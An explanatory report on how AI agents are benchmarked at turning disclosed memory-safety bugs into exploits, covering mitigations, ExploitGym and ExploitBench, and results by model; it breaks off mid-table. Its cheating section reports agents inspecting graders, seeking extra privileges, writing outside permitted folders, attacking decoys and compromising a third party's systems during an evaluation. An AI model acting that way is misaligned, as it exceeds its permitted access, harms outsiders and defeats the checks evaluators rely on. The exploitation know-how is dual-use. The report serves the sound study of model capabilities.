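# Can AI models turn disclosed vulnerabilities into working exploits against memory-protected software?

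## From a disclosed bug to a working exploit

An exploit is an input or program that uses a software flaw to do something the software's security model forbids, such as running the attacker's own code. Writing exploits for well-defended software has long been work for a small number of specialists. Researchers now test whether AI agents can do it. These agents are language models that work in a loop with a command line, a compiler and a debugger. In a common form of the test, the agent starts from a flaw that is already public and must write an exploit for it, despite the obstacles that the software's makers have spent decades adding.

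These flaws are mostly memory-safety bugs. Most operating-system kernels, browsers and media libraries are written in C and C++, which rely on the programmer to keep every memory access inside the right object. Programs find objects through pointers, which are stored memory addresses, and a memory-safety bug makes a program follow a pointer that no longer leads where it should. Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2013), in *SoK: Eternal War in Memory*, divide these errors into two families. A spatial error runs past the edge of an object, as when a program copies 300 bytes into a space meant for 256. A temporal error uses an object after the program has freed its memory (a "use-after-free"), when something else may be stored there. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert (2026), in *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*, also include type confusion, where code treats an object of one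 kind as an object of another. In all these cases the program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and whoever supplied the input may be able to influence which memory and which values.

### What disclosure gives away

A zero-day vulnerability is unknown to the software's maintainers, so whoever uses it must first have found it. An N-day vulnerability is public, usually with a fix, and remains usable on any machine where the fix has not been installed. The fix shows which lines the developers changed, and a reader can often work backwards from the change to find what was wrong with the old version. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which tests agents on 41 bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine, gives each agent the patch, so it treats reaching the faulty lines as the minimum result and calls it "mostly a patch-reading exercise".

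A disclosed bug often comes with more than a patch. Chromium, the open-source project beneath Chrome, keeps the crashing inputs from its automated bug finder private, but its developers ship tests with their fixes. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) recovered triggering inputs from those tests for *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities. For the Linux kernel, Google's syzbot service provides small programs that trigger the bugs it reports, and Google's kernelCTF competition provides complete exploits with write-ups. Other public entries have a patch but no triggering input. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write the missing inputs for a set of these, then checked the results by hand and kept only the inputs that worked. The exercise therefore does not show how often the model failed.

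### Why a crash is not yet an attack

An input that triggers the bug is called a proof of vulnerability. It typically crashes the program, and once the program stops, the attacker can no longer control what it does. Crashing a server can itself do harm, but an attacker needs much more than a crash to run code on it.

Whether a bug causes a crash is an unreliable guide to whether it can be exploited. Some crashes are harmless, and V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome, has a testing mode that filters out those its developers regard as unexploitable, according to the V8 project's sandbox readme. Other bugs look trivial but turn out to be serious. Wang and colleagues describe a V8 bug report from October 2025 whose input tripped an internal check in the developers' debug build but produced only an ordinary error in the release build. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 turned that bug into code execution with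 several protections switched off, but failed with them on. Lee and Brumley add that bugs in V8's just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine code while a page runs, rarely cause crashes, because the compiler emits wrong code and keeps running.

### The stages in between

Lee and Brumley describe exploitation as a ladder and grade 16 separate capabilities along it. A hypothetical photo viewer can illustrate their order. It reads the length of a caption from the image file and copies that many bytes into a fixed-size buffer without checking that they fit.

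The attacker's file must be valid enough for the viewer to reach the faulty code that handles the caption. It must then trigger the bug by declaring a caption longer than the space set aside for it. A file that does both is a proof of vulnerability. The extra bytes overwrite whatever lies next in memory, and the viewer most likely crashes.

The next stage is to turn that accident into a primitive, a limited capability that the attacker can use reliably and repeatedly. The most valuable primitives are reading and writing memory at a chosen address. A bug seldom provides either at the start. More often, it lets the attacker corrupt a few bytes in one place and build the exploit from there. Szekeres and colleagues explain that the first error can corrupt another pointer, and that the program's later use of that pointer causes a second error, over which the attacker may have more control.

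An attacker who can write to memory can do little without knowing where to write, so Jacobs and colleagues model knowledge separately from capability. They list four kinds of knowledge: where code is located, what the code contains, where data is located, and what the data means. Different steps of an exploit require different kinds. For example, replacing a stored code address may require knowing both where that address is stored and a useful value to replace it with.

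The last step is to take control of execution. Programs constantly read addresses from memory to find the code to run next. When a function finishes, it reads its return address from the stack, the region that holds local variables and records of unfinished function calls. Other code addresses are stored in function pointers, many of them on the heap, where a program keeps the objects it creates while running. An attacker who can change one of these addresses can divert execution and may then achieve arbitrary code execution, the ability to run code of their choice in the target.

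Lee and Brumley say that each tier of their ladder strictly enables the one above it. Jacobs and colleagues object to such linear models in general, because developing a real exploit is often a loop in which the attacker uses a weak primitive to learn something, then uses that knowledge to gain a stronger primitive, sometimes with more than one vulnerability. The two views are compatible if the ladder is used to record how far someone got. The loop describes the work itself more accurately, and it also explains why protections matter so much, since they determine how many times the attacker has to repeat it.

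### Non-executable memory and stack canaries

Memory protections make a bug harder to exploit but do not remove it. Early exploits put machine code in the malicious input and redirected execution to it. Modern processors can block this by marking memory as data only, so that nothing in it will run, a protection often called Data Execution Prevention (DEP). Attackers can still reuse code that the program already contains. Szekeres and colleagues see no policy that could stop an attack at that stage, because a program must be able to run its own code. DEP is also harder to apply in browsers, because a just-in-time compiler has to write new machine code into memory and then run it.

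A stack canary is a random value that the compiler places between a function's local buffers and its return address to protect that address. The function checks the value before it returns. An overflow that runs from a buffer into the return address also overwrites the canary, so the check fails and the program halts. The check doesn't detect a write that goes directly to the return address, and it doesn't protect the heap. Szekeres and colleagues rank canaries, along with some related Windows checks, as the weakest of the widely used protections. An attacker who can make the program disclose the canary's value can include that value in the overflow and pass the check.

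### Guessing an address

Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) hides where a program's code and data are in memory. Each time the program starts, the operating system puts its regions of memory in random positions. ASLR covers the main program as well as its libraries only if developers compile the main program as position-independent code, which works wherever it is loaded. In 2013 Szekeres and colleagues found that most Linux distributions still left the main program at a fixed address, to avoid an average slowdown of 10%. The *Compiler Options Hardening Guide for C and C++*, published by the OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, now routinely recommends position-independent code for executables.

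If randomisation can start a memory region at any of 2^n equally likely places, one blind guess is right with probability 2^-n. For n = 28, that is about one in 268 million. A wrong guess usually crashes the program. If the region moves to a new random position at each restart, the attacker learns nothing from the failure and needs 268 million attempts on average, which would take eight and a half years at one per second. If the position stays the same, the attacker can rule out wrong guesses and needs about half as many attempts. With only 8 random bits, 256 attempts at the same rate take just over four minutes, which is why Szekeres and colleagues considered randomisation ineffective against brute force on 32-bit machines, where there is little room for randomness.

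If the attacker learns the address of one known item in the region, they can work out the position of everything else in it, because ordinary ASLR moves a region as a block. The probability of a correct guess rises from 2^-28 to 1. A larger n would not have helped, since a full leak reveals all the bits, however many there are. If a leak reveals only k of the n bits, the probability is 2^-(n-k).

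Randomisation turns one step into several, because the author of the malicious photo can no longer write the needed address into the file in advance. The exploit first has to make the viewer leak an address without crashing, because a restart would randomise the layout again. The rest of the attack then has to be worked out from that address while the same copy of the program is still running. A canary of m random bits adds a separate secret, so a blind guess at both succeeds with probability 2^-(n+m), and an exploit that overwrites the canary has to leak it too. Each step also has to leave the program in a state where the next step can work.

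The kernel, the core of the operating system, has its own version, KASLR, which chooses the kernel's position when the machine boots. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Self-Protection* says that successful attacks almost always rely on kernel addresses, and that randomising them makes leaks more valuable. A leaked address stays useful until the next reboot, because the kernel keeps its position until then. Linux has closed some of the easier leaks. Up to version 4.14, a common way of printing a pointer in kernel messages showed the raw address, and from 4.15 it shows a scrambled value.

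The same documentation distinguishes statistical defences like these from deterministic ones such as read-only memory, which hold regardless of what the attacker knows. *Linux Kernel Self-Protection* (2017), in the magazine *;login:*, calls statistical defences generally weaker for this reason, though still of practical value. The arithmetic supports this judgement, because these defences are very hard to get past without a leak but give no protection once the attacker has one.

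### Constraining where execution can go

Control-flow integrity defends against the final stage of an exploit and does not rely on a secret. *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety* (2025) defines it as a guarantee that each function call can only lead to the start of a compatible function, no matter how memory has been corrupted. An attacker who has overwritten a function pointer can no longer send execution to an arbitrary spot in the code, but can still send it to a compatible function. Windows 10, Android and Chrome enforce some form of control-flow integrity.

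Return addresses need separate protection, which a shadow stack provides. The system keeps a protected second copy of each return address and compares the two when the function returns. Unlike a canary, this catches a direct overwrite as well as a continuous one. Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology supports such checks in hardware, and Red Hat (2022) lists the compiler settings that turn it on. A shadow stack doesn't protect function pointers, so it should be combined with control-flow integrity. With both, according to *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety*, a program always runs as a properly nested sequence of function calls.

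That is a strong guarantee about code, but attackers can also target data. Szekeres and colleagues give the example of a variable that records whether the current user is an administrator. If an attacker changes it, the program grants the privileges as it normally would, with no diverted pointer or unexpected function call. According to *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (2025), a review of this class of attack, such attacks are as harmful as hijacking control flow and can get past non-executable memory, ASLR and control-flow integrity. ASLR can still hinder some of them, however. Corrupting a neighbouring variable may require no address, but attacking data elsewhere in memory depends on knowing where that data is.

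Jacobs and colleagues also point out that control-flow integrity, a late defence, takes effect only after an attacker has gained some capability, and that its guarantee depends on assumptions about the rest of the program. They cite earlier work on C and C++ programs that had this protection and that developers had partly rewritten in Rust, a memory-safe language. Each measure worked on its own, but the code pointers in the Rust parts were unprotected, so attackers could use them to get around control-flow integrity. A list of enabled protections is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a target is to exploit.

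### The two sandboxes in a browser

V8 needs a different kind of defence because its bugs tend to be subtle logic errors rather than plain overflows, as *The V8 Sandbox* (2024) explains. For example, the compiler may drop a bounds check because it wrongly concludes that an array cannot have shrunk in the meantime. Rewriting the compiler in a memory-safe language would not help, because the memory corruption happens in the code the compiler produces. Every Chrome exploit caught in real use from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in a renderer, the process that handles web content, and 60% of those bugs were in V8.

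The V8 heap sandbox is therefore designed on the assumption that memory in the engine's heap will be corrupted, and it confines the damage to that heap. Without the sandbox, an attacker would normally look for an object on the heap that contains a raw pointer, and change the pointer to gain access to the whole process. The sandbox replaces raw pointers to memory inside it with 40-bit offsets, which cannot reach beyond its one terabyte of address space, and moves references to anything outside into a protected table. The overhead on typical workloads is around 1% or less.

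Trusted code outside the sandbox is still open to attack because it has to read data from the sandbox and may make false assumptions about it. Bars, Bernhard and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection*, observe that an attacker with full control of the sandboxed data still cannot corrupt trusted data unless the trusted code has a bug. They built a tool that looks for such bugs by tampering with values as trusted code loads them. The V8 project also assumes that attackers can read memory outside the sandbox, and promises only to stop harmful writes.

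Chrome's older process sandbox, which encloses the V8 sandbox, runs the renderer as a separate process with few rights, so an attacker who has achieved code execution there still cannot freely use the rest of the machine. The attacker can still reach the content inside that process and any bugs in the more privileged parts of the system it can communicate with. *The V8 Heap Sandbox* (2024), a talk at the security conference OffensiveCon, described a typical attack through V8 as a chain of three bugs: one in V8, one in the V8 sandbox, and one in Chrome's process sandbox.

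### Userspace programs, browser engines and kernels

Wang and colleagues test agents on three kinds of target and find that turning on standard protections sharply reduces the number of successful exploits, though some still work. One kind is userspace programs, which are ordinary applications and libraries that run outside the kernel, such as the video tool FFmpeg. They are comparatively self-contained and have good debugging tools. A program that reads one file and exits can still be awkward to attack, because the attacker gets no feedback between steps.

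A browser engine removes that difficulty because it runs whatever script a web page supplies, so the attacker's script can use a leaked address immediately. Szekeres and colleagues saw this pattern in the browser exploits they examined in 2013. The engine is still hard to exploit because it is complex and the heap sandbox adds another boundary. The benchmarks from Wang and colleagues and from Lee and Brumley both run V8 as a standalone program, outside Chrome, so success in either one does not amount to taking over a full browser.

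In the kernel tests, the attacker already has a restricted process on the machine and tries to gain kernel privileges. Wang and colleagues give four reasons this is harder. All processes share the kernel's heap, so other activity keeps disturbing the layout an exploit relies on. Many kernel bugs are race conditions, which appear only when two operations overlap, and the attacker cannot fully control the timing. Behaviour varies with the kernel's version and configuration, so an approach that works on one build may need reworking for another. And when an attempt fails, the crash leaves very little information about why.

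## How a benchmark decides that an exploit works

A benchmark needs an oracle, an automatic test of whether an agent achieved a stated result. Testing for a crash is simple because you can run the input and see whether the program stops. Exploits are harder to verify because success can mean anything from reading a few bytes to running code, and an agent may get the expected result in a way the designers never intended. The two main exploitation benchmarks, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, both appeared in May 2026 and handle this problem differently.

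### Tests that stop at a crash

Most earlier benchmarks for memory-safety bugs counted a crash as success. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) uses 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, all found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's automatic bug-finding service. The agent receives the source code from before the fix and a short description of the bug (median 24 words), and must write an input that triggers the bug. The benchmark runs that input on builds of the program from before and after the fix. If only the older build reports an error, the agent has reproduced the right bug.

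The compiler adds checks called sanitizers to both builds. They detect invalid memory accesses and similar errors while the program runs, and produce a crash report when they find one. Judging an input this way takes little effort and is repeatable, and comparing the two builds ties the result to one bug. CyberGym also counts inputs that trigger an error in the fixed build, since these suggest an incomplete fix or a different bug. Some of the agents' inputs also crashed the latest versions of the programs, and the team traced these crashes to 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

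A crash, however, doesn't show that a bug can be exploited. In CyberGym, 30.4% of the bugs are reads past the end of a heap object, and another 19.0% are uses of uninitialised memory. Such errors may leak information, but many give an attacker no way to change anything, and reproducing one earns the same credit as reproducing a dangerous write. Crash tests can also miss serious bugs, such as V8 compiler errors that rarely cause a crash. Lee and Brumley, who built ExploitBench, consider crash detection an easy standard to meet, because a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on many generated inputs, can already trigger bugs.

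The older tests had also become too easy. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), written for Anthropic, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues say that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Claude Mythos Preview when the company announced the model. This is a developer's claim about its own product, but the ExploitGym paper also reports that leading models do well on many earlier cybersecurity benchmarks.

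### ExploitGym's secret flag

ExploitGym grew out of CyberGym and has the same first author, Zhun Wang. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), a group at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy had already started its own prototype when it learned that the CyberGym team was planning something similar. The joint benchmark has 898 instances: 520 in userspace programs from 161 projects, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel.

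For each instance, the agent receives the source code, the build scripts, a compiled copy of the target, the script that launches it, a text description of the bug and a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that triggers the bug. CyberGym tests whether agents can produce such an input, so that step is already done here. Wang and colleagues can also provide the patch, but they withhold it by default to make the conditions realistic. That choice is debatable for N-day vulnerabilities, whose fixes are usually public. On the other hand, real attackers often have to write the triggering input themselves.

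The agent can take apart and debug its own copy of the target, but it has to attack a second copy in a separate environment, which it can contact repeatedly and reset when something goes wrong. That environment contains a flag, a secret string that the benchmark newly generates so that the agent cannot know it in advance. No legitimate function of the target reveals the flag. To get it, the agent has to run code that the security model forbids, either inside the attacked process (for userspace programs and V8) or with kernel privileges (for Linux).

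This check only works if there is no easier way to reach the flag. Wang and colleagues removed functions from V8's standalone program that would have let a script run system commands or read files. They left out targets that execute scripts with access to the system, because one line of ordinary script would reach the flag there. They also rebuilt the userspace programs without sanitizers, which would have stopped every exploit at its first memory error.

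### Flags won through the wrong bug

A captured flag proves that the agent ran forbidden code, but it doesn't reveal which bug made that possible. Wang and colleagues count a success only if a second AI agent, the judge, also concludes that the exploit used the intended vulnerability. The judge receives the full record of the run, the files the agent produced and the original information about the bug. The difference between flags and successes is large for most models, as these results with the protections under test switched off and a two-hour limit show:

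| Model | Flags | Successes | Successes as share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

The apparent gap between the two leading models depends on the measure. Mythos Preview captured 8% more flags than GPT-5.5 but had 31% more successes.

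Wang and colleagues read the runs behind these gaps and found that, most often, the agent had noticed a more powerful flaw near the one it was studying and switched to it. Less often, it decided that the given bug was not exploitable and looked for another by reading source code or, in a few instances, running a fuzzer.

Neither pattern looks like a lack of skill, and the team calls these solutions an important capability signal in their own right, but it still uses successes as the main measure. Old versions of real software contain many flaws, some much easier to exploit than the intended one, and a model may already know about them. Requiring every model to exploit the same bug makes their results comparable. Defenders also often need to know how dangerous one particular flaw is.

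The success count therefore estimates how often an agent can exploit a given bug, while the flag count estimates how often it can break a given old program by any available means. An attacker would care more about the flag count, at least when targeting machines that run the same old version. For updated machines, the flag count is too high an estimate because some of those easier bugs have since been fixed.

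### How accurate the agent judge is

To validate the judging, two of the researchers labelled a sample of 59 runs that had captured a flag, according to whether the exploit reached and triggered the intended vulnerable code. They excluded one case that neither could settle, which left 30 exploits of the intended bug and 28 of something else. A judge running GPT-5.5 agreed with the human label in all 58 cases. A judge running Claude Opus 4.6 agreed in 56, and in the other two it wrongly approved an exploit of an unrelated bug. Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement expected by chance, was 1.00 for the first judge and 0.93 for the second.

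Both judges then scored 313 runs and agreed on 294, or 93.9%. Human reviewers settled the other 19. This procedure did not cover the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 experiments, which Anthropic ran in collaboration with the researchers and which only the Claude judge scored. The leading result therefore depends on the more lenient of the two judges, which comes from the same company as the model it was judging.

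A rough calculation suggests that this makes little difference. Claude wrongly approved 2 of the 28 unrelated exploits in the sample, or about 7%. At that rate, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would have exploited other bugs. With only 28 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate extends to about 23.5%. Even at 23.5%, roughly 136 genuine successes would remain, still more than GPT-5.5's 120.

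Wang and colleagues also want the judge to reject runs that reproduce a known public exploit, but the human labels used in the validation recorded only whether an exploit triggered the intended code. A copied exploit for the right bug would pass that check, so the 58 out of 58 result does not measure how well the judge detects copying.

### The 16 capabilities of ExploitBench

ExploitBench covers far less software in much more detail. Its 41 bugs are all in V8, and every run uses V8's normal release build with its deployed protections on, including the heap sandbox. The agent receives the source code with its history up to the fix, a short description, the patch, compiled versions from before and after the fix, and a debugger, but no proof of vulnerability. ExploitGym instead supplies the triggering input and withholds the patch. The difference is smaller in practice because Lee and Brumley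 left in the triggering tests that come with many V8 patches.

The agent submits scripts to a grader, which checks for the ladder's 16 capabilities. Lee and Brumley group these into five tiers, numbered so that Tier 1 is the most serious:

| Tier | What the agent must demonstrate | How the oracle checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Coverage (2 capabilities) | Reach the patched function and the patched lines | A special build records which code ran |
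| 4. Triggering (3) | Make the bug visible through a different outcome, a sanitizer report or a crash | The script runs on the vulnerable and the fixed build |
| 3. Primitives inside the heap sandbox (4) | Find an object's address, forge an object, and read and write sandboxed memory | The script answers random challenges |
| 2. Primitives beyond the sandbox (5) | Locate three regions of memory, and read and write anywhere in the process | The script answers random challenges |
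| 1. Control (2) | Redirect execution and run the attacker's own code | The process reaches a random address, then performs a random action that ordinary JavaScript cannot request |

The oracles are deterministic, so the same submission with the same random seed always gets the same result. They do not use a language model to decide. Most of the checks are inside the grader's modified copy of V8. The agent may modify and rebuild its own copy, but it cannot alter the grader's.

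An agent can call the grader any number of times, and a capability stays credited once it has been shown. The agent can demonstrate a read in one script and a write in another, which lets it test parts before combining them. A Tier 2 result therefore doesn't mean that a single script had all the credited capabilities. For arbitrary code execution, however, one script has to perform every step, and the run ends as soon as the agent achieves it.

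Yan, in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, makes the general case for this kind of partial credit, which shows in more detail how far an agent gets along the attack chain. Partial credit also makes the headline numbers easier to misread. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the ExploitBench leaderboard, plots the average share of capabilities that an agent demonstrates. An agent that earned every capability in Tiers 5, 4 and 3 on every bug, and none in the more advanced tiers, would score 56% (9 of 16 capabilities) without leaving the heap sandbox. The number of bugs on which an agent reached code execution is a better guide to complete exploits. In the ExploitBench paper's main comparison, that number was 18 of 41 for Mythos Preview and zero for the other eight models.

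### Random challenges over three rounds

A script could fake a memory read by printing the expected answer. To prevent this, the grader places a secret value in memory, gives the script its address and checks what the script returns. The script can return the right value reliably only if it can read from an address it has just been given. To test writing, the grader specifies a location and checks whether the right value arrives there. The results travel through a separate channel, so a script can't pass by printing a correct-looking answer.

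The grader repeats this in three rounds, each with new secrets and a new memory layout, and credits a capability only if the script succeeds in all three. If an agent hard-codes an address it found while debugging, the script fails in the next round because the object is somewhere else. A working exploit has to find the address again each time, as it would against any target with ASLR.

A submission is very unlikely to pass by guessing. One of the challenges uses a random 32-bit number, so a blind guess has a 2^-32 chance of being right in one round and a 2^-96 chance in all three. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that contained a copied or invented address, and none received credit for it. Many of these may have been honest mistakes or placeholders, since the paper's standard example is a number with the digits 12345678.

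Requiring an exploit to pass all three rounds also makes it harder for unreliable exploits to score. An exploit that works half the time has a one in eight chance of passing all three. Lee and Brumley accept that this gives too little credit to unreliable exploits, but the agent can reduce the penalty by submitting again. If the attempts are independent, ten submissions of the same script have a 74% chance of passing at least once. So the three rounds almost always catch copied addresses but are only a modest test of reliability. They also cannot detect an agent that remembers a published technique and applies it with fresh addresses.

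### Breadth with a judge, depth with fixed oracles

ExploitGym can cover three very different kinds of software because a secret flag works for all of them, whatever the exploit looks like. Wang and colleagues then use a judging agent to decide whether the tested agent used the right bug, because the decision requires reading the record of a long run, looking things up and reasoning over several steps. Human review of every run would be more trustworthy but would scale badly.

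Lee and Brumley reject language-model judges because they consider them biased and inaccurate in ways that depend on the model. They also argue that the difference between claiming a primitive and demonstrating it is too important to judge by reading the transcript. They are concerned about training too, because developers increasingly use benchmarks to supply rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, and inconsistent verdicts add noise to those rewards. ExploitGym's validation weakens the claim of inaccuracy, but only for the specific question its judge answers. It doesn't address the concern about training, and 58 cases are too few to show how accurate a judge would be against a model that had learned to persuade it.

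Fixed oracles also have drawbacks. Lee and Brumley's check for code execution relies on a peculiarity of V8, so another browser engine would need a different check. It also rejects some real exploits, including any whose last step is to start an existing helper program. They made the check this strict deliberately, because routes to a flag can differ widely in difficulty, but they concede that ExploitGym's flag is better for counting how many bugs lead to any code execution at all.

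Fixed oracles also don't entirely settle which bug an agent used. Lee and Brumley say their oracles are "aligned by design", meaning that they need no extra check for the intended bug. In Tier 4, the comparison with the patched build supports that. For the higher tiers, however, the paper describes a grader that tests primitives on the vulnerable build, where any other bug in the same version could supply them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports such a case. The company built an internal version of ExploitBench with 20 newer V8 bugs. During the test, its model Astra discovered two unknown vulnerabilities and used them in an exploit chain, so the result measures more than the ability to exploit a disclosed bug.

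Because ExploitGym is so broad, nobody knows the highest possible score. Most of its tasks have no known exploit, and some of the bugs may be impossible to exploit. Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks, or 17%. Those 157 are 66% of the 239 tasks that at least one agent solved in any of the team's experiments, including some with a longer time limit. The true success rate on exploitable bugs probably lies between these two figures. ExploitGym also gives no credit for partial progress, so an agent that gains the ability to write anywhere in memory but then runs out of time scores zero.

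The benchmarks also count attempts differently. ExploitGym gives each agent one attempt per task. ExploitBench's main results combine three runs, and a capability counts if any run achieved it. An agent that solves a task half the time would have a 50% chance of being credited with it under ExploitGym's method and an 87.5% chance under ExploitBench's. Percentages from the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable, even for V8 alone.

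It is partly unclear who ran the ExploitBench tests. Cheng and colleagues say that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and that Lee and Brumley verified the results. The ExploitBench paper says that Anthropic supplied credits for its models but was not involved in the measurements. This disagreement matters less because the oracles are fixed, so anyone who has the submitted scripts can regrade them. Accounts of ExploitGym also differ. Cheng and colleagues say that all models received identical prompts, while Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. How that file affected the model's score is unknown.

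### Cheating and the July 2026 incident

Agents also tried to get around the rules in ordinary runs. Lee and Brumley's audit of 615 ExploitBench runs flagged 19 cases in which agents tried to inspect the grader or obtain extra privileges, and two in which they tried to write files outside their permitted folder. The environment blocked every attempt. While building the benchmark, the team had closed two loopholes, one that would have let a script read the grader's secrets from disk and another that would have let it fake a crash. Such defences can only block tricks that the designers anticipate or notice.

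OpenAI acknowledges that its agents compromised a third party's systems in July 2026 while running ExploitGym. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) took the incident as a sign of how aggressively agents may pursue a goal, including by finding unintended ways to get information they need for an evaluation. The oracle is therefore only part of the evidence behind a score. A correct flag shows that an exploit worked, but the agent may have obtained the exploit from elsewhere. To rule that out, evaluators need a record of everything the agent did and had access to, preferably examined by someone outside the developer.

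The incident is a reason to be more cautious about scores that a company reports for its own models without publishing the runs. It is not direct evidence against the scores published in May, which came from separate runs. Wang and colleagues restricted the agents' network access in those runs, partly to keep them from searching the web for solutions.

OpenAI has since turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a test of cheating, with decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the public product's safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran this test on its own models, in a simulated environment it had designed after the incident, so Astra might still cheat in other settings. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is especially concerning for difficult benchmarks, because some tasks in OpenAI's test may have been impossible,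 and an agent can only pass an impossible task by cheating. ExploitGym contains an unknown number of impossible tasks.

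## Where models stop between a crash and code execution

Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench's first results in May 2026. They tested nine models on 41 V8 bugs, with the heap sandbox on and three runs per bug. Eight of the models were publicly available. The ninth, Mythos Preview, was a research preview they accessed through a collaboration with Anthropic. The results don't cover models released since, such as OpenAI's Astra.

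A run ended after 300 turns, or earlier if the model achieved code execution or gave up. A turn is one round of thinking plus one tool call, such as running a command or submitting a script for grading. Lee and Brumley limited turns because a cap on money or time would penalise models with expensive or slow providers. In this main comparison, all nine models used the same plain scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop) and received no coaching.

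The table counts the bugs on which each model demonstrated at least one capability from a tier in any of its three runs.

| Model | Reached patched code (Tier 5) | Triggered the bug (Tier 4) | Primitive inside sandbox (Tier 3) | Primitive outside sandbox (Tier 2) | Redirected execution (Tier 1) | Ran its own code (Tier 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | 18 |
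| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly every model reached the patched code on nearly every bug, as expected, since each had the patch. The models began to differ when they had to trigger the bug. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, triggered five bugs, and Mythos Preview triggered 37. A model needs only one of a higher tier's capabilities to be counted in that tier, so a model that can find an object's address but cannot read or write memory still counts in Tier 3.

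### The two barriers

The eight public models mostly failed at one of two points. The table below shows how often a model that reached one stage also reached the next. It pools results for the four stronger public models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) and for the four weaker ones (Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1, MiniMax M2.7 and Haiku 4.5), so a bug that two models triggered counts twice.

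| Models | From trigger to primitive inside sandbox | From inside to outside sandbox | From outside sandbox to code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weaker public models | 3 of 40 (8%) | 0 of 3 | none got this far |
| Four stronger public models | 51 of 95 (54%) | 2 of 51 (4%) | 0 of 2 |
| Mythos Preview | 35 of 37 (95%) | 21 of 35 (60%) | 18 of 21 (86%) |

These rates are approximate because a model can sometimes build a primitive without first producing a crash. In Lee and Brumley's timeline of one Mythos Preview run, the crash comes after the first primitives inside the sandbox.

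The first barrier is getting from triggering a bug to building a primitive, which requires controlling exactly what goes wrong in memory. The weaker models rarely managed this. GLM-5.1 did it three times, and the others never did.

The stronger public models got past that point about half the time, but then almost always stopped at the heap sandbox. Escaping the sandbox usually requires a second flaw, in the trusted code outside it, and ExploitBench describes only the first flaw to the agent. The scores don't show whether Mythos Preview worked out those second steps itself or reproduced published ones from its training data.

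The sandbox stopped Mythos Preview, the strongest model, on 14 of the 35 bugs where it had a primitive inside. The model escaped on the other 21 (60%) and usually went on to complete the exploit. Lee and Brumley put its chance of escaping, which takes it from Tier 3 to Tier 2, at "essentially 1", but they calculate this using only the 21 bugs where it escaped, so the result has to be 1.

GPT-5.5 came closest to a full exploit among the public models. In one of its three runs on CVE-2024-2887, a WebAssembly bug, it demonstrated every capability except code execution. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on the same bug in all three of its runs, taking a median of 118 turns.

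Brumley, who is also chief AI and science officer at the security company Bugcrowd, wrote in an article for the company that GPT-5.5 bypassed the sandbox on around 50% of the bugs. In the paper's main comparison, it did so on only two of 41, or 5%. Even in its best configuration on Lee and Brumley's leaderboard, which added OpenAI's own command-line tool and automatic prompts, it bypassed the sandbox on ten bugs, or 24%. The 50% figure is much closer to Mythos Preview's results.

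### WebAssembly bugs and compiler bugs

The public models' results varied widely by type of bug. They did best on type confusions in WebAssembly, a binary code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. A type confusion may make the engine read an address as a number or a number as an address, which is already close to what an attacker needs to find objects or forge them.

Lee and Brumley say these bugs suited the models because WebAssembly's type system is small, the relevant code sits close together, and public descriptions of V8's internals cover the short path from a type confusion to a primitive. A model that has read the patch can follow the problem from start to finish.

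Bugs in the just-in-time compiler are harder for models to exploit. The compiler rewrites a function in several passes, and whether the faulty code is reachable can depend on their order. The model must also work out when V8 stops interpreting the function and starts running the compiled version. These bugs rarely cause a crash, so the model gets little feedback. According to Lee and Brumley, the public models built no primitives from compiler bugs.

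Mythos Preview's 18 successes are more varied in bug type. Six came from WebAssembly type confusions, three from what Lee and Brumley call the compiler family, and nine from a group of historical bugs. They conclude that bug type largely stops predicting success once a model can reliably build general primitives.

That conclusion seems plausible, but these numbers only weakly support it. Half of the successes belong to a group defined by age rather than type. The compiler family is also a loose category, since one of its three labels is Ignition, V8's interpreter, and another is a feature of the JavaScript language. We also can't calculate Mythos Preview's success rates without knowing how many bugs it attempted in each group. Its successes do show that its ability was not confined to the WebAssembly bugs that were easiest for the other models.

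### How much longer each step takes

Lee and Brumley write that each step up the ladder takes roughly ten times as many turns as the last. Their own measurements do not show this. The following averages cover the runs that reached each tier:

| Model | First Tier 5 capability | First Tier 3 capability | First Tier 2 capability |
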